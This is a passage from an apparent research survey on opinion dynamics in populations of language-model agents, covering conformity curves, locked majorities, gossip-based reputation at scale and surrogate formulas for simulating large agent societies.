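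*NetworkGames* varied both the model and the network, and cooperation differed nearly four times as much between models as between networks. The tournaments suggest that this ratio would depend on the prompt and the error rate. In the 2012 experiment with people, cooperation differed by under 4 percentage points between the two networks, but Rand and colleagues showed that a fixed network can matter more when the benefits of cooperation are large enough.

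## What rule do language-model agents follow when they see what others think?

Researchers have to measure a language-model agent's rule from its choices, since they don't write the rule themselves as they do in classical opinion models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* for nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, ranging from "pro-UN" and "anti-UN" to "cats" and "dogs". The same S-shaped curve, with only two adjustable numbers, fitted nearly all the combinations of model and opinion pair.

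In the main simulations, 50 copies of one model each hold opinion A or opinion B. At each step, the program picks one agent at random and shows it a shuffled list of all the other agents and their opinions. The agents' names are random strings. The prompt tells the agent to reply only with the opinion it wants to support. It includes no arguments, no explanation of the topic and no record of the agent's previous opinion.

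### A curve with two numbers

The majority margin *m* is the share of agents who hold A minus the share who hold B. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, 0.4 when 70% hold A and 30% hold B, and 1 when everyone holds A. The probability that an agent chooses A is

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1. The conformity strength *β* sets how steep the curve is. At *β* = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it nearly always joins the majority. The bias *h* moves the curve sideways. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when *m* = −*h*, which means B leads by 55% to 45% if *h* = 0.1 and by 65% to 35% if *h* = 0.3.

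The table shows the curve at *β* = 2 for these two biases.

| Agents who hold A | Chance of choosing A, *h* = 0.1 | Chance of choosing A, *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 7% |
| 5% | 4% | 8% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 94% | 97% |

With *h* = 0.3, the chance of choosing A is higher than A's share in every row, so A gains support from any of these starting points. With *h* = 0.1, A gains support from an even split but loses it if 20% of agents hold A, because the next agent to update then chooses A 12% of the time. Support keeps falling until about 3.5% of agents hold A, where the chance of choosing A equals its share. The group then stays mostly with the other opinion, even though its members are biased towards A.

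### How a population locks against its own bias

In a large population, each update pulls *m* towards 2*P*(*m*) − 1, which is tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)). The population is therefore in equilibrium when

*m* = tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))

At *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, this equation has three solutions. At *m* = 0.97 nearly everyone holds A, and at *m* = −0.93 nearly everyone holds B. The third, at about −0.20, is a tipping point where about 60% of agents hold B. Above that share, the population moves towards −0.93, and below it, towards 0.97. At *h* = 0.3, only a solution near 0.99 remains.

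As the bias grows, the locked state and the tipping point move towards each other until they merge and disappear. At that moment the curve tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) just touches the straight line *m*, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve at an equilibrium is *β*(1 − *m*²). Setting this to 1 gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/*β*) for the locked side. The equilibrium equation can also be rearranged as *h* = artanh(*m*)/*β* − *m*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting the value of *m* into it gives the largest bias that still permits locking:

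*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*))/*β*

For *β* = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27, so a bias of 0.1 permits a locked state and a bias of 0.3 does not. The limit is 0.14 at *β* = 1.5 and 0.43 at *β* = 3, so groups that conform more strongly can stay locked against stronger biases. When *β* is 1 or less, no group can lock. The same equations describe the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which *β* is inverse temperature and *h* is an external magnetic field.

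In a finite population, the locked state is metastable, because enough agents will eventually choose A by chance to carry the group past the tipping point. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the rule implies that this takes tens of thousands of updates per agent in a group of 50, and at least tens of millions in a group of 100.

### How many opinion pairs can lock

When the agents run on Google's Gemma 3 27B, one of the pairs that lock is "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Every group that started evenly split moved towards self-identification. When 70% of agents started with biological sex classification, some groups ended on each side, and when 90% did, nearly all stayed with it. Gemma groups always moved to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B did not lock on the gender pair.

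De Marzo and colleagues fitted *β* and *h* for each combination and counted the opinion pairs that fell below the limit. These made up more than 60% of pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had lower conformity strengths, so fewer of their pairs could lock.

They then tested the limit by starting groups with 95% of agents on the opinion the model was biased against, using 20 random pairs per model and ten runs per pair. Groups below the limit generally stayed on that opinion, and those above it moved to the favoured one. This is good evidence for the formula, because the formula predicts a whole group's behaviour from how single agents choose.

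Changing the randomness of the models' output made little difference. Five versions of the prompt's opening also gave the same S-shape, but the fitted numbers shifted enough to move some pairs across the limit. A list of "vulnerable" opinions is therefore specific to a particular model and prompt.

De Marzo and colleagues expect locking to become more common as models improve, because more capable models follow the majority more closely. Their evidence is limited. In each of three model families, the larger of two models tended to have a higher *β*, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. A larger model can also have stronger biases, which would make locking less likely.

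### Stubborn agents and hysteresis

A locked group can stay changed after the influence that changed it is gone. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents pushed 50 ordinary Gemma agents to the opposite side, and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

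The ordinary agents respond to the margin among everyone they see, including the stubborn ones. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, it takes about 28 stubborn supporters of B per 100 ordinary agents to tip a group from A to B. If they leave, the group stays at B, and it then takes about 11 stubborn supporters of A per 100 ordinary agents to bring it back. The agents have no memory, but between these two thresholds the group's opinion depends on its history, an effect physicists call hysteresis.

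De Marzo and colleagues traced this loop by raising and lowering the number of stubborn agents in small steps, each time starting from the group's last state. The observed thresholds clustered around the predicted ones, and in some cases fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough. A group with too little time to adjust at each step would also lag and produce a loop, so the runs in which the stubborn agents left are more direct evidence of locking.

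### What the experiment leaves out

In this study, a group is "misaligned" if it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, whether or not the opinion it holds is harmful. A group locked on pasta would count as misaligned if its model leaned towards pizza. If the model's bias were harmful, misalignment would be an improvement. The bias *h* is estimated from agents that see a list of other opinions, so it may not match what a model answers alone.

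The list may account for some of the conformity. A prompt with 45 lines ending in "pasta" and five ending in "pizza" makes "pasta" a likely next word for any text predictor. All five versions of the prompt used the same kind of list, so comparing them can't show whether the agents were following the majority or repeating a frequent word. The difference would matter in a conversation, where agents exchange arguments instead of labels.

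Agents that know their own previous answer can be harder to persuade. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, placed agents on small-world networks and told each one its last answer and what percentage of its neighbours disagreed. The response to disagreement was again S-shaped, but Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its neighbours disagreed, while GPT-4o mini could change its answer when only a minority disagreed. Switching an agent from "yes" to "no" also took a different amount of pressure from switching it back, so a single bias and a single conformity strength may not describe agents with memory.

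The groups also consisted of copies of one model. In *naming games*, where agents try to settle on a shared word, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's choice takes over when different models mix. The outcome of a mixed population therefore can't be predicted by averaging its members' biases.

### Can a group be too large to agree?

An earlier study, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), suggested that agents lose the ability to agree as their group grows. It used much the same procedure and gave agents no reason to prefer either option, so *h* was 0. For most models, *β* fell in larger groups.

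Unanimity needs a higher *β* than a stable majority does. When everyone holds A, an agent still chooses B with a probability of about e^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents produces about *N*e^(−2*β*) dissenters per round. Unanimity can last only if this number is below about 1, which requires *β* to exceed ½ ln *N*, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. On this criterion, the critical group size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues compared these figures with the limit of roughly 200 people for a cohesive informal group. They also found that critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test.

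Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with six models and traced the limit to how agents read long lists. All six followed a 75% to 25% majority in groups of any size. In GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, the response to narrow majorities weakened as the list grew. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals for each opinion, its *β* stopped falling. The totals made no difference to DeepSeek's model, whose *β* had stayed at about 1.9 without them.

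This shows that a long list weakens GPT-4o's conformity when the model is asked which opinion to support. It can apparently still identify a narrow majority when asked to do so. When Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common, its sensitivity did not fall in larger groups, and the earlier study found no major difference in simple counting tasks.

The critical sizes in the two studies are not comparable because the studies define them differently. Itkin puts the limit where *β* falls to 1 and even a lasting majority becomes impossible, which gives about 900 agents for GPT-4o instead of 80. DeepSeek's model has no critical size by his criterion. But with a *β* of 1.9, unanimity would last only in groups of up to about 45 agents, and a much larger population would settle with about 97% of agents on one side.

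Newer models may not have such a limit at practical sizes. In the 2026 study, *β* stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, while the bias tended to shrink. A higher *β* and a smaller bias both make locking easier. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that above a critical size, a population's behaviour converges to what a mean-field model predicts.

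Critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that can overturn an established convention. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies in small populations but approaches a fixed value as they grow, and that a mean-field model reproduces this value. The agents met in pairs and remembered recent encounters, so mean-field models can work even when agents don't see the whole population.

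### The right speed but the wrong destination

Most agents on a network see only their neighbours, and many opinions are a matter of degree. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a group follows the DeGroot model, in which each agent repeatedly takes a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours'. Twenty Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The prompt told each agent to give its own opinion a weight of 80% or 60% and divide the rest equally among its neighbours. A separate model scored every message from "against" to "for", and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

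The DeGroot model closely predicted the measured time for disagreement to halve. In the model, disagreement is eventually multiplied each round by |*λ*₂|, where *λ*₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. This factor is smaller when the network is better connected and agents give less weight to themselves. Disagreement should then halve every ln 2/(−ln |*λ*₂|) rounds, which is 3.1 rounds for *λ*₂ = 0.8 and 6.6 for *λ*₂ = 0.9.

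The model failed to predict which opinion the agents would settle on. It predicts that the final opinion will be an average of the starting opinions, weighted by each agent's influence in the network. The actual final opinions differed from this prediction by 0.32 on average, about a third of the scale. The model predicted the correct category ("for", "neutral" or "against") 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Agents who started in favour of Bitcoin often turned against it, while those who started against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, agents drifted in favour.

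A small bias shared by all the agents can explain both results. Suppose that each round, every agent averages its neighbours' opinions and then adds 0.01. The addition doesn't change the differences between agents, so they converge as fast as they would without it. But the group's average rises by 0.01 per round, so a group that starts at 0.5 reaches the top of the scale after 50 rounds.

The prompt told agents to average, which may also help explain the close match in speed. When Yazici and colleagues removed the numerical weights, the final disagreement roughly doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165.

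*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much the drift depends on the model. In this system, a formula updates each agent's belief, and the language model only expresses and interprets opinions. Groups that started at an average of 0.50 ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. All four used the same formula, so the differences came from models that consistently misread opinions in one direction. As the share of committed agents rose from 5% to 40%, the majority's average opinion changed smoothly, with no sharp tipping point.

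Bias may even predict opinions nearly as well as bias and social influence together. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compared several formulas on conversations that had not been used to fit them. The error was 0.0352 for a formula with bias, starting opinions and neighbours' influence, and 0.0357 for the same formula without neighbours' influence.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, makes the strongest claim against network models. He measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters revised their confidence in a statement after seeing another agent's view. Some revisions moved past the other agent's view or away from it, which averaging can't produce. In simulations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in outcomes. For four of the eight models, the simulated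 populations became confident that false claims were true.

Dhayalkar's result concerns where populations end up, so it is compatible with the network setting the speed of agreement, as in Yazici and colleagues' experiment. His evidence for repulsion needs more caution, because his measure doesn't separate repulsion from unrelated drift. He divides an agent's change of opinion by its signed distance to the other agent, and treats a negative result as moving away. But an agent that drifts from 0.60 to 0.65 whatever it hears would also score −0.5 after meeting an agent at 0.50.

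Dhayalkar also argues that a biased population will drift to the extreme whatever opinions it starts with. His proof assumes that the average push stays the same as opinions change. That assumption fails on De Marzo and colleagues' S-curve, where a large enough majority can reverse the direction of the push, so the starting point can decide the outcome. Averaging has no such tipping point, which may be why groups choosing between two labels can lock, while groups expressing degrees of opinion usually drift to wherever their model's bias takes them.

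### When similar agents are connected

Homophily, the tendency of similar agents to be connected, can keep groups apart by limiting whom they hear. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) varied homophily in networks of 100 agents who debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Opinions ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and the agents started at the two extremes.

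The language model decided only whether to accept, reject or ignore the other agent's argument. The program then moved the agent's opinion one step closer to the other agent's if it accepted and one step further away if it rejected. The experimenters therefore chose to make rejection cause repulsion. A model that rejects an argument might otherwise have kept its opinion.

With camps of equal size, Llama 3.2 3B agents moved towards agreement with the statement when the camps were well connected. They moved more slowly as homophily rose, and several opinions remained when homophily was complete. Gemma 3 4B agents stayed at the extremes on every network. That result doesn't show whether they ignored opposing arguments or rejected them, because an agent already at 0 or 6 can't move further away.

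Gemma's behaviour changed when agents also saw how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. On networks with many links between the camps, groups of Gemma agents moved towards agreement, even when only 30% of the agents agreed at the start. With complete homophily, the camps remained separate. Cau and colleagues used one network for each level of homophily and repeated the debates ten times on it, so some of the differences between levels may be due to the particular networks used.

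### Why some studies find camps and others find consensus

*Agent-based Modeling* (2026) contrasts several earlier experiments with opposite results. It reports that in a 2024 study by Chuang and colleagues, networks of language-model agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports one's existing view. In 2025, Piao and colleagues observed polarisation among thousands of agents that formed their own networks. Wang and colleagues also found it that year, on fixed networks where an algorithm selected whom each agent heard.

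These results conflict less than they seem to, because agents in the different studies heard different opinions. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which rebuilt Wang and colleagues' simulation, reports that the original exposed agents to neighbours with similar beliefs. This can keep groups divided even if their members would agree after hearing everyone. Piao and colleagues' result reveals more about the agents themselves, because its agents chose their own contacts.

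Labelling other agents as friends or opponents can also produce camps. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, that exchanged short messages for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona and two inboxes, one for messages from "friendly" connections and one for messages from "unfriendly" connections. Agents mostly started with weak opinions and became more committed as they talked. Groups ended in indifference, polarisation or consensus.

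El and colleagues fitted a version of De Marzo and colleagues' curve that gives friendly and unfriendly neighbours separate strengths. It predicted the agents' opinions on new questions better than the standard alternatives, and it also worked on types of network not used in the fitting. Agents were drawn towards friendly neighbours more strongly than they were pushed away from unfriendly ones, which favours consensus. Groups could still move away from their first majority. On mathematics problems, agents with the correct answer had more influence, and wrong majorities became correct more often than correct ones became wrong. On political statements, opinions often drifted to the right.

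Instructions can also push agents towards agreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the prompt gave the dissenting agents a private belief and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Between 55% and 65% of agents conformed in groups of 10 to 40. Group size therefore mattered little under this instruction, but these rates don't show how often agents would conform without it.

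Whether a society counts as polarised also depends on the measure. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, ran 991 simulations of 100-agent societies with different mixes of personality, on a platform whose feed favoured posts from agents with similar opinions. Societies with more varied personalities were more polarised when measured by the spread of opinions, but less polarised when measured by how far agents were segregated into like-minded camps. In societies with uniform personalities, opinions were similar, but agents who did differ had little contact with each other.

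## Can a simple model predict how a large population of AI agents behaves?

De Marzo and colleagues measured how single agents respond to a majority and used the result to predict how groups of 50 would settle. A deployed population may have thousands or millions of agents, and a full-size trial is expensive. Two proposals from 2026 aim to forecast the outcome from cheaper measurements. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) calculate how often a social mechanism such as gossip enters into a decision and how much it then changes that decision. Itkin replaces each agent with a short formula and works out in advance when this substitution is safe.

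### Reach multiplied by response

Wu and Xiao write the effect of a mechanism in a population of *N* agents as

*E*(*N*) = Σ *q*ⱼ(*N*)Δⱼ(*N*) + interactions

*E*(*N*) is the difference in behaviour between a population with the mechanism and an otherwise identical one without it. Each *j* is a route by which information can reach an agent, *q*ⱼ is the share of decisions that route reaches, and Δⱼ is the change in behaviour when it reaches one. The last term covers routes that affect one another.

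With a single route, the formula is a weighted average. Suppose agents help a partner 65% of the time when they know nothing about it, and 13% of the time when they have heard that it refused to help someone. If 10% of decisions are informed, agents help in 0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 65% = 59.8% of cases. This is 5.2 percentage points below 65%, or 10% of the 52-point gap between the two rates.

A researcher can often calculate *q* from the program code that determines who meets whom and who receives which message. For language-model agents, the researcher has to measure Δ by giving the agents single decisions with and without the information. If Δ is unknown for any active route, Wu and Xiao make no forecast for the whole population.

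### Changing who meets whom

Wu and Xiao first tested this approach on agents with written rules, comparing versions of a mechanism that should respond differently to population size. The effect in the last row of the table is the change in the share of decisions to give, so −0.45 means a drop of 45 percentage points.

| Mechanism | Version that fails in large populations | Version that does not |
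|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Random partners: collapses between 20 and 40 agents | Fixed neighbours: about 10% cooperate, from 10 to 100,000 agents |
| Consensus | Agents sample neighbours on a ring: freezes into blocks from about 30 agents | Agents sample the whole population: consensus at every size |
| Group judgement | Agents see earlier answers: accuracy stays near 69% | Agents answer separately: accuracy rises from 75% to 100% |
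| Reputation | Penalty divided by *N*: effect goes from −0.43 to 0 | Fixed penalty: effect stays near −0.45 |

In the first row, agents with random partners either always defected or played tit for tat, and they remembered their last 20 encounters. An agent that helped lost 1, and its partner gained 3. Let *w* be the chance that a tit-for-tat player remembers its current partner. If half the population plays tit for tat, such a player earns 1 − ½(1 − *w*) per meeting on average, and a defector earns 1½(1 − *w*). Tit for tat therefore earns 2*w* − 1 more than defection, so it does better only when *w* is above one half. Once its memory is full, *w* is 1 − (1 − 1/(*N* − 1))²⁰, which is 66% for 20 agents and 41% for 40. The calculation therefore predicts that cooperation collapses between 20 and 40 agents, which matches the observed result.

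The "lattice" in the comparison was a ring on which each agent had two neighbours and copied the more successful one. Its agents did not remember or retaliate, so it differed from the random-partner version in more than who met whom. Giving the tit-for-tat players fixed partners was a cleaner test, and it restored cooperation.

In the third row, each agent has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. Agents who see earlier answers follow their own clue until one answer leads by two, and then everyone copies the leading answer. The first lead of two is correct with probability 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, and appears after about four clues on average. A thousand more agents would add no information, because they would all copy.

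The reputation result depends on one term in the code, which divides the penalty for refusing to help by the number of agents, *N*. With 1,000 agents, each refusal lowers an agent's reputation by 0.0006, while reputations recover at a rate of 2% per round. So no agent's reputation falls below 0.5, the level at which others start refusing to help.

### How far gossip travels

Wu and Xiao's simulation of gossip can be used to illustrate the full calculation. An agent that is refused help tells four randomly chosen others, and each report has a 10% chance of disappearing per round, so it lasts ten rounds on average. Agents' probability of giving is spread evenly between 40% and 90%, with an average of 65%. Those who have heard a bad report about their partner give a fifth as often, which is 13% on average, so Δ is 0.13 − 0.65 = −0.52.

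If a share *k* of decisions are refusals, *f* agents hear about each one and a report lasts *τ* rounds, then the share of informed decisions is approximately

*q* ≈ *kfτ*/(*N* − 1)

With *k* = 0.35, *f* = 4 and *τ* = 10, the formula gives 14/(*N* − 1), or 14% for 100 agents and 1.4% for 1,000. For ten agents it gives more than 100%, because it doesn't account for reports that reach agents who already know. The next table compares the measured shares, multiplied by −0.52, with the effect observed in the simulation.

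| | Share of decisions informed | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip, 10 agents | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.387 |
| Gossip, 1,000 agents | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Public record | about 0.93 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

The agents respond to a report the same way in all three rows. A public record works at every size tested because every agent can see every refusal.

The formula also gives the population size above which gossip fails. If gossip works only when it informs at least 20% of decisions, the limit is about 71 agents. The limit rises to about 141 if each victim tells eight others instead of four, or if reports last twice as long. In a population of a million, each victim would have to tell about 57,000 others for gossip to work.

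Wu and Xiao tested this relationship by varying *f* and *τ* and measuring the population size at which the informed share fell below a threshold. When agents could store any number of reports, that population size was proportional to *fτ*, with a fitted exponent of 1.00. Two versions with the same product but different reach and lifetime both fell below the threshold at 63 agents.

In an earlier version, agents could hold only 20 reports and the exponent was 0.245, so doubling *fτ* would have raised the limit by only about 19%. That result failed the test Wu and Xiao had set in advance, and they suggest that new reports pushed out old ones. In their approximation, with *k* = 0.35 and room for 20 reports, the average lifetime falls from 10 rounds to 5.9 when *f* is 4 and to 4.2 when *f* is 8, so doubling *f* raises the product of *f* and the average lifetime by only 42%. But the second version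 also changed the definition of failure, so the comparison doesn't show that limited memory was the cause.

A separate experiment with agents that learn by trial and error supports the same conclusion. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents that spread reputations by gossip cooperated less in populations of 30 and 60 than in a population of 10. Each pair still met about five times per episode, so fewer repeat meetings can't explain the decline. The paper suggests that cooperation fell because gossip needed more steps to cross the larger networks. The larger populations also had no extra training, which may also have reduced cooperation.

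### Counts, percentages and changing models

To measure Δ for language models, Wu and Xiao asked a model whether to give up one credit so that a partner would receive three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave when it had no information about the partner, and never gave when a note reported that the partner had kept its credit in an earlier round. The same note about someone else made no difference. Five of the six model configurations showed this pattern, although Claude Opus 4.8 still gave half the time after such a note about its partner.

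The wording can determine whether population size matters. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4 Flash, in reasoning mode, gave to a partner after five bad reports.

| Stated population | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report gives a count ("five participants") | 17% | 25% | 17% |
| Report also gives the percentage (12.5%, 2.5%, 0.5%) | 30% | 75% | 79% |

The count version used milder wording, so results can be compared within each row but not between rows. The stated population made no detectable difference when the reports were given as a count, but when they were given as a percentage, the same five reports lost most of their effect as the population grew. Claude Sonnet 5 had a threshold for percentages. It never gave when 25 of 40 participants had complained, but gave 96% of the time when 25 of 200 had.

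A reputation system could therefore fail as an agent platform grows if the platform displays "0.5% of users reported this agent" instead of "5 users reported this agent". This assumes the number of reports stays the same. If reports grow in proportion to the population, the percentage stays constant and the count rises.

The effect also varies between models. When three reports in a population of 1,000 were also expressed as 0.3%, DeepSeek's rate of giving rose from 0% to 88%, but GPT-5.5's rose only to 17% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's to 4%. Each rate is based on 24 decisions.

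Measured responses can also go out of date quickly. The rate at which uninformed agents gave rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed. If agents never give after a bad report, this shift alone changes Δ from −0.6 to −0.93 and makes the predicted effect of gossip more than 50% larger. The direction of the response was more stable. In repeated tests, a report about the partner still reduced giving, and a report about someone else did not.

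### Which forecasts failed

Wu and Xiao wrote down predictions before running many of their tests, and they list twelve that failed, were inconclusive or had inadequate criteria. They expected Claude Sonnet 5 to respond to three reports in the same way at every stated population size, even when the text included a percentage. That prediction failed all four of its criteria, which is how they discovered the model's threshold. The companion prediction for DeepSeek succeeded, though they had allowed a generous margin of 20 points either way. They forecast giving rates of 40% and 68% at stated populations of 40 and 200, and the results were 50% and 71%.

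Their forecasts of where a mechanism fails are also rough. For one published model with limited memory, they predicted a size that was too small by a factor of 2 to 2.5. But they predicted all 20 payoff differences in an existing program for repeated prisoner's dilemmas, including a change of sign between 24 and 48 players. Because that program is deterministic, this confirms that they read its code correctly but is little evidence about less predictable agents.

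The test closest to a real society combined language-model decisions with programmed gossip and one scripted defector. Gossip led to ten refusals with eight agents but didn't influence any of the 945 decisions with 64. The formula matched the overall effect exactly at both sizes when the final round was left out, but its predictions for the whole run failed. The match at 64 agents is weak evidence for the measured responses, because the formula multiplies Δ by zero there and any value of Δ would have matched.

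The scripted defector was needed because, in full games without one, language-model agents gave almost every time before the last round, whatever the payoffs, so they had nothing to report through gossip. Wu and Xiao also kept the record of predictions themselves instead of registering it with an outside body.

### Replacing each agent with a formula

Wu and Xiao's method predicts whether a mechanism keeps working as a population grows. Itkin's method goes further by simulating the population with a surrogate, a formula with few parameters fitted to an agent's measured choices. His work is a single-author preprint, and most of its results come from DeepSeek models.

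The researcher first classifies what each agent perceives, to predict how the surrogate's error will change with population size, and checks that the outcome of interest depends on the agents' behaviour at all. The researcher then collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from the language model, using the simulation's own prompts, and fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to them. A laptop can run this formula for any number of agents. Finally, the researcher compares the resulting population's behaviour with a published result that was not used in the fitting.

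Itkin's main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. In the original simulation, unemployment and inflation had a correlation of −0.62. Itkin's surrogate model, fitted to decisions DeepSeek made with step-by-step reasoning, gave −0.67 for 100 households. Collecting 6,000 decisions cost 67 cents.

The close match depends on the model and the prompt. Related models with the same prompt gave correlations of −0.78 and −0.84. Without reasoning, the first model gave −0.43, or +0.04 when the prompt described inflation in stronger language. The correlation also depends on population size. For one surrogate, it strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500. So the experiment shows that a short formula can reproduce this kind of relationship, but not that it would have predicted the original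 number.

A surrogate can also be a full table of a language model's responses. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* studies agents that meet in random pairs, try to choose the same word from two options and remember their last five meetings. An agent's memory can be in any of 1,365 states. The researchers stored the model's word probabilities for each state, and simulations using this table closely matched direct runs of the language models. This is stronger evidence than a match with a published figure, because the surrogate and the live agents play the same game.

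Either kind of surrogate needs updating when the agents change. *APS* (2026), a study of methods for simulating very large populations, used a neural network trained on 8 million language-model decisions to simulate 10 million agents. According to the study, switching to another model, prompt format or population would generally require new data and retraining.

### What each agent sees

A surrogate that models one average agent works best when all agents see the same population-wide signal, such as an inflation rate, because chance differences between their choices then cancel out. If each agent has a 60% chance of working, the share at work typically varies by 4.9 percentage points with 100 agents and 0.49 points with 10,000. The error shrinks as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents.

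This averaging fails when groups of agents share the same distortion. Suppose a population has five communities, and each sees a news feed that makes inflation look higher or lower than it is. Adding members to these communities doesn't reduce the error, because members of the same community are misled in the same way. The error shrinks only as the number of communities grows, and going from 5 to 80 cuts it to a quarter. Using a separate average agent for each community removes the problem.

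When agents interact only locally, an average may leave out the contact network that determines the outcome. Itkin gives the example of Smallville, a simulated town where a party invitation spread by word of mouth to 13 of 25 language-model residents. In a surrogate model where everyone could talk to everyone, the invitation reached all 25. When residents talked only to about six acquaintances each, it reached 11.4 on average. The town's network was not available, so Itkin had to assume the number of acquaintances, and the result ranged from about 7 with four acquaintances to 19 with ten.

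Memory complicates prediction further. When Itkin gave DeepSeek a history of encounters, the past encounters together carried 47% as much weight as the current one in its next change of attitude. A formula that uses only the current signal would miss the effect of past encounters.

### Why a curved response matters

Even private errors, which differ independently from agent to agent, may not cancel. Suppose the true signal is 0.5, but half the agents see 0.3 and half see 0.7. If each agent spends a share of its income equal to the signal it sees, the average share is 0.5, as it would be if they all saw the true signal. If the share is instead the square of the signal, the average is (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29, whereas an average agent that sees 0.5 would spend 0.25. The surrogate is wrong by 0.04 however many agents there are.

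Larger populations still help up to a point, because random variation hides this fixed error when there are few agents. Itkin puts the turning point at

*N** = *v*/*m*²

where *m* is the fixed error and *v* is the variance between agents' responses that comes from their different perceptions. In the example, *m* is 0.04 and *v* is 0.04, so *N** is 25. Beyond that size, the forecast improves little. If all agents see the same signal, curvature causes no such error, because nobody's perception differs from anyone else's.

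Itkin found both cases in one DeepSeek model. Its spending decisions varied almost linearly with the signal, with an *N** of about 25,000. Its decisions about whether to work were strongly curved, with an *N** of about 29 (or 140 by another estimate from the same data). For work decisions, the surrogate's error stayed at 0.018 as the number of agents rose from 100 to 3,200, although Itkin had predicted that it would shrink. Two of his five predictions for work decisions failed, and he identified curvature as the cause only afterwards. A calculation from the fitted curve also gives an error of 0.018.

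He repeated the test with 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. In 12 of them, the error behaved as predicted for shared and community signals. But the populations in these tests were copies of the fitted formulas, not live language models. The tests therefore show how errors average out when agents follow such formulas, but not how well the formulas describe agents in a running society.

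Small errors at each step can also build up. Suppose a surrogate adds an error of 0.018 at every step. If existing errors shrink by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 0.18. If they grow by 10% per step, the upper bound on the total after 30 steps is about 3, which is too large to be informative for a quantity between 0 and 1. Errors grow in this way near a tipping point, so a surrogate may describe both stable states well and still predict that the population will settle in the wrong one.

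Chance has a similar effect in small populations. In the word-choice game, either word can win a particular run if the population is below a threshold size. In larger populations, the mean-field model holds and the same word always wins. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* found that this threshold ranged from 2 agents for Llama with the words "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

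### Matching the model to the deployment

The choice of model depends mainly on how a platform distributes information.

| What agents see | Suitable model | Error of a single average agent as the population grows |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feed | One average agent | Shrinks as 1/√*N* |
| A feed for each community | One average agent per community | Levels off, and shrinks only with more communities |
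| A separately varied feed for each agent | One average agent if responses are nearly straight, otherwise an average over the different feeds | Shrinks, then levels off if responses are curved |
| Messages from their own contacts | A simulation of the contact network, with memory if agents have it | Does not disappear and may grow |

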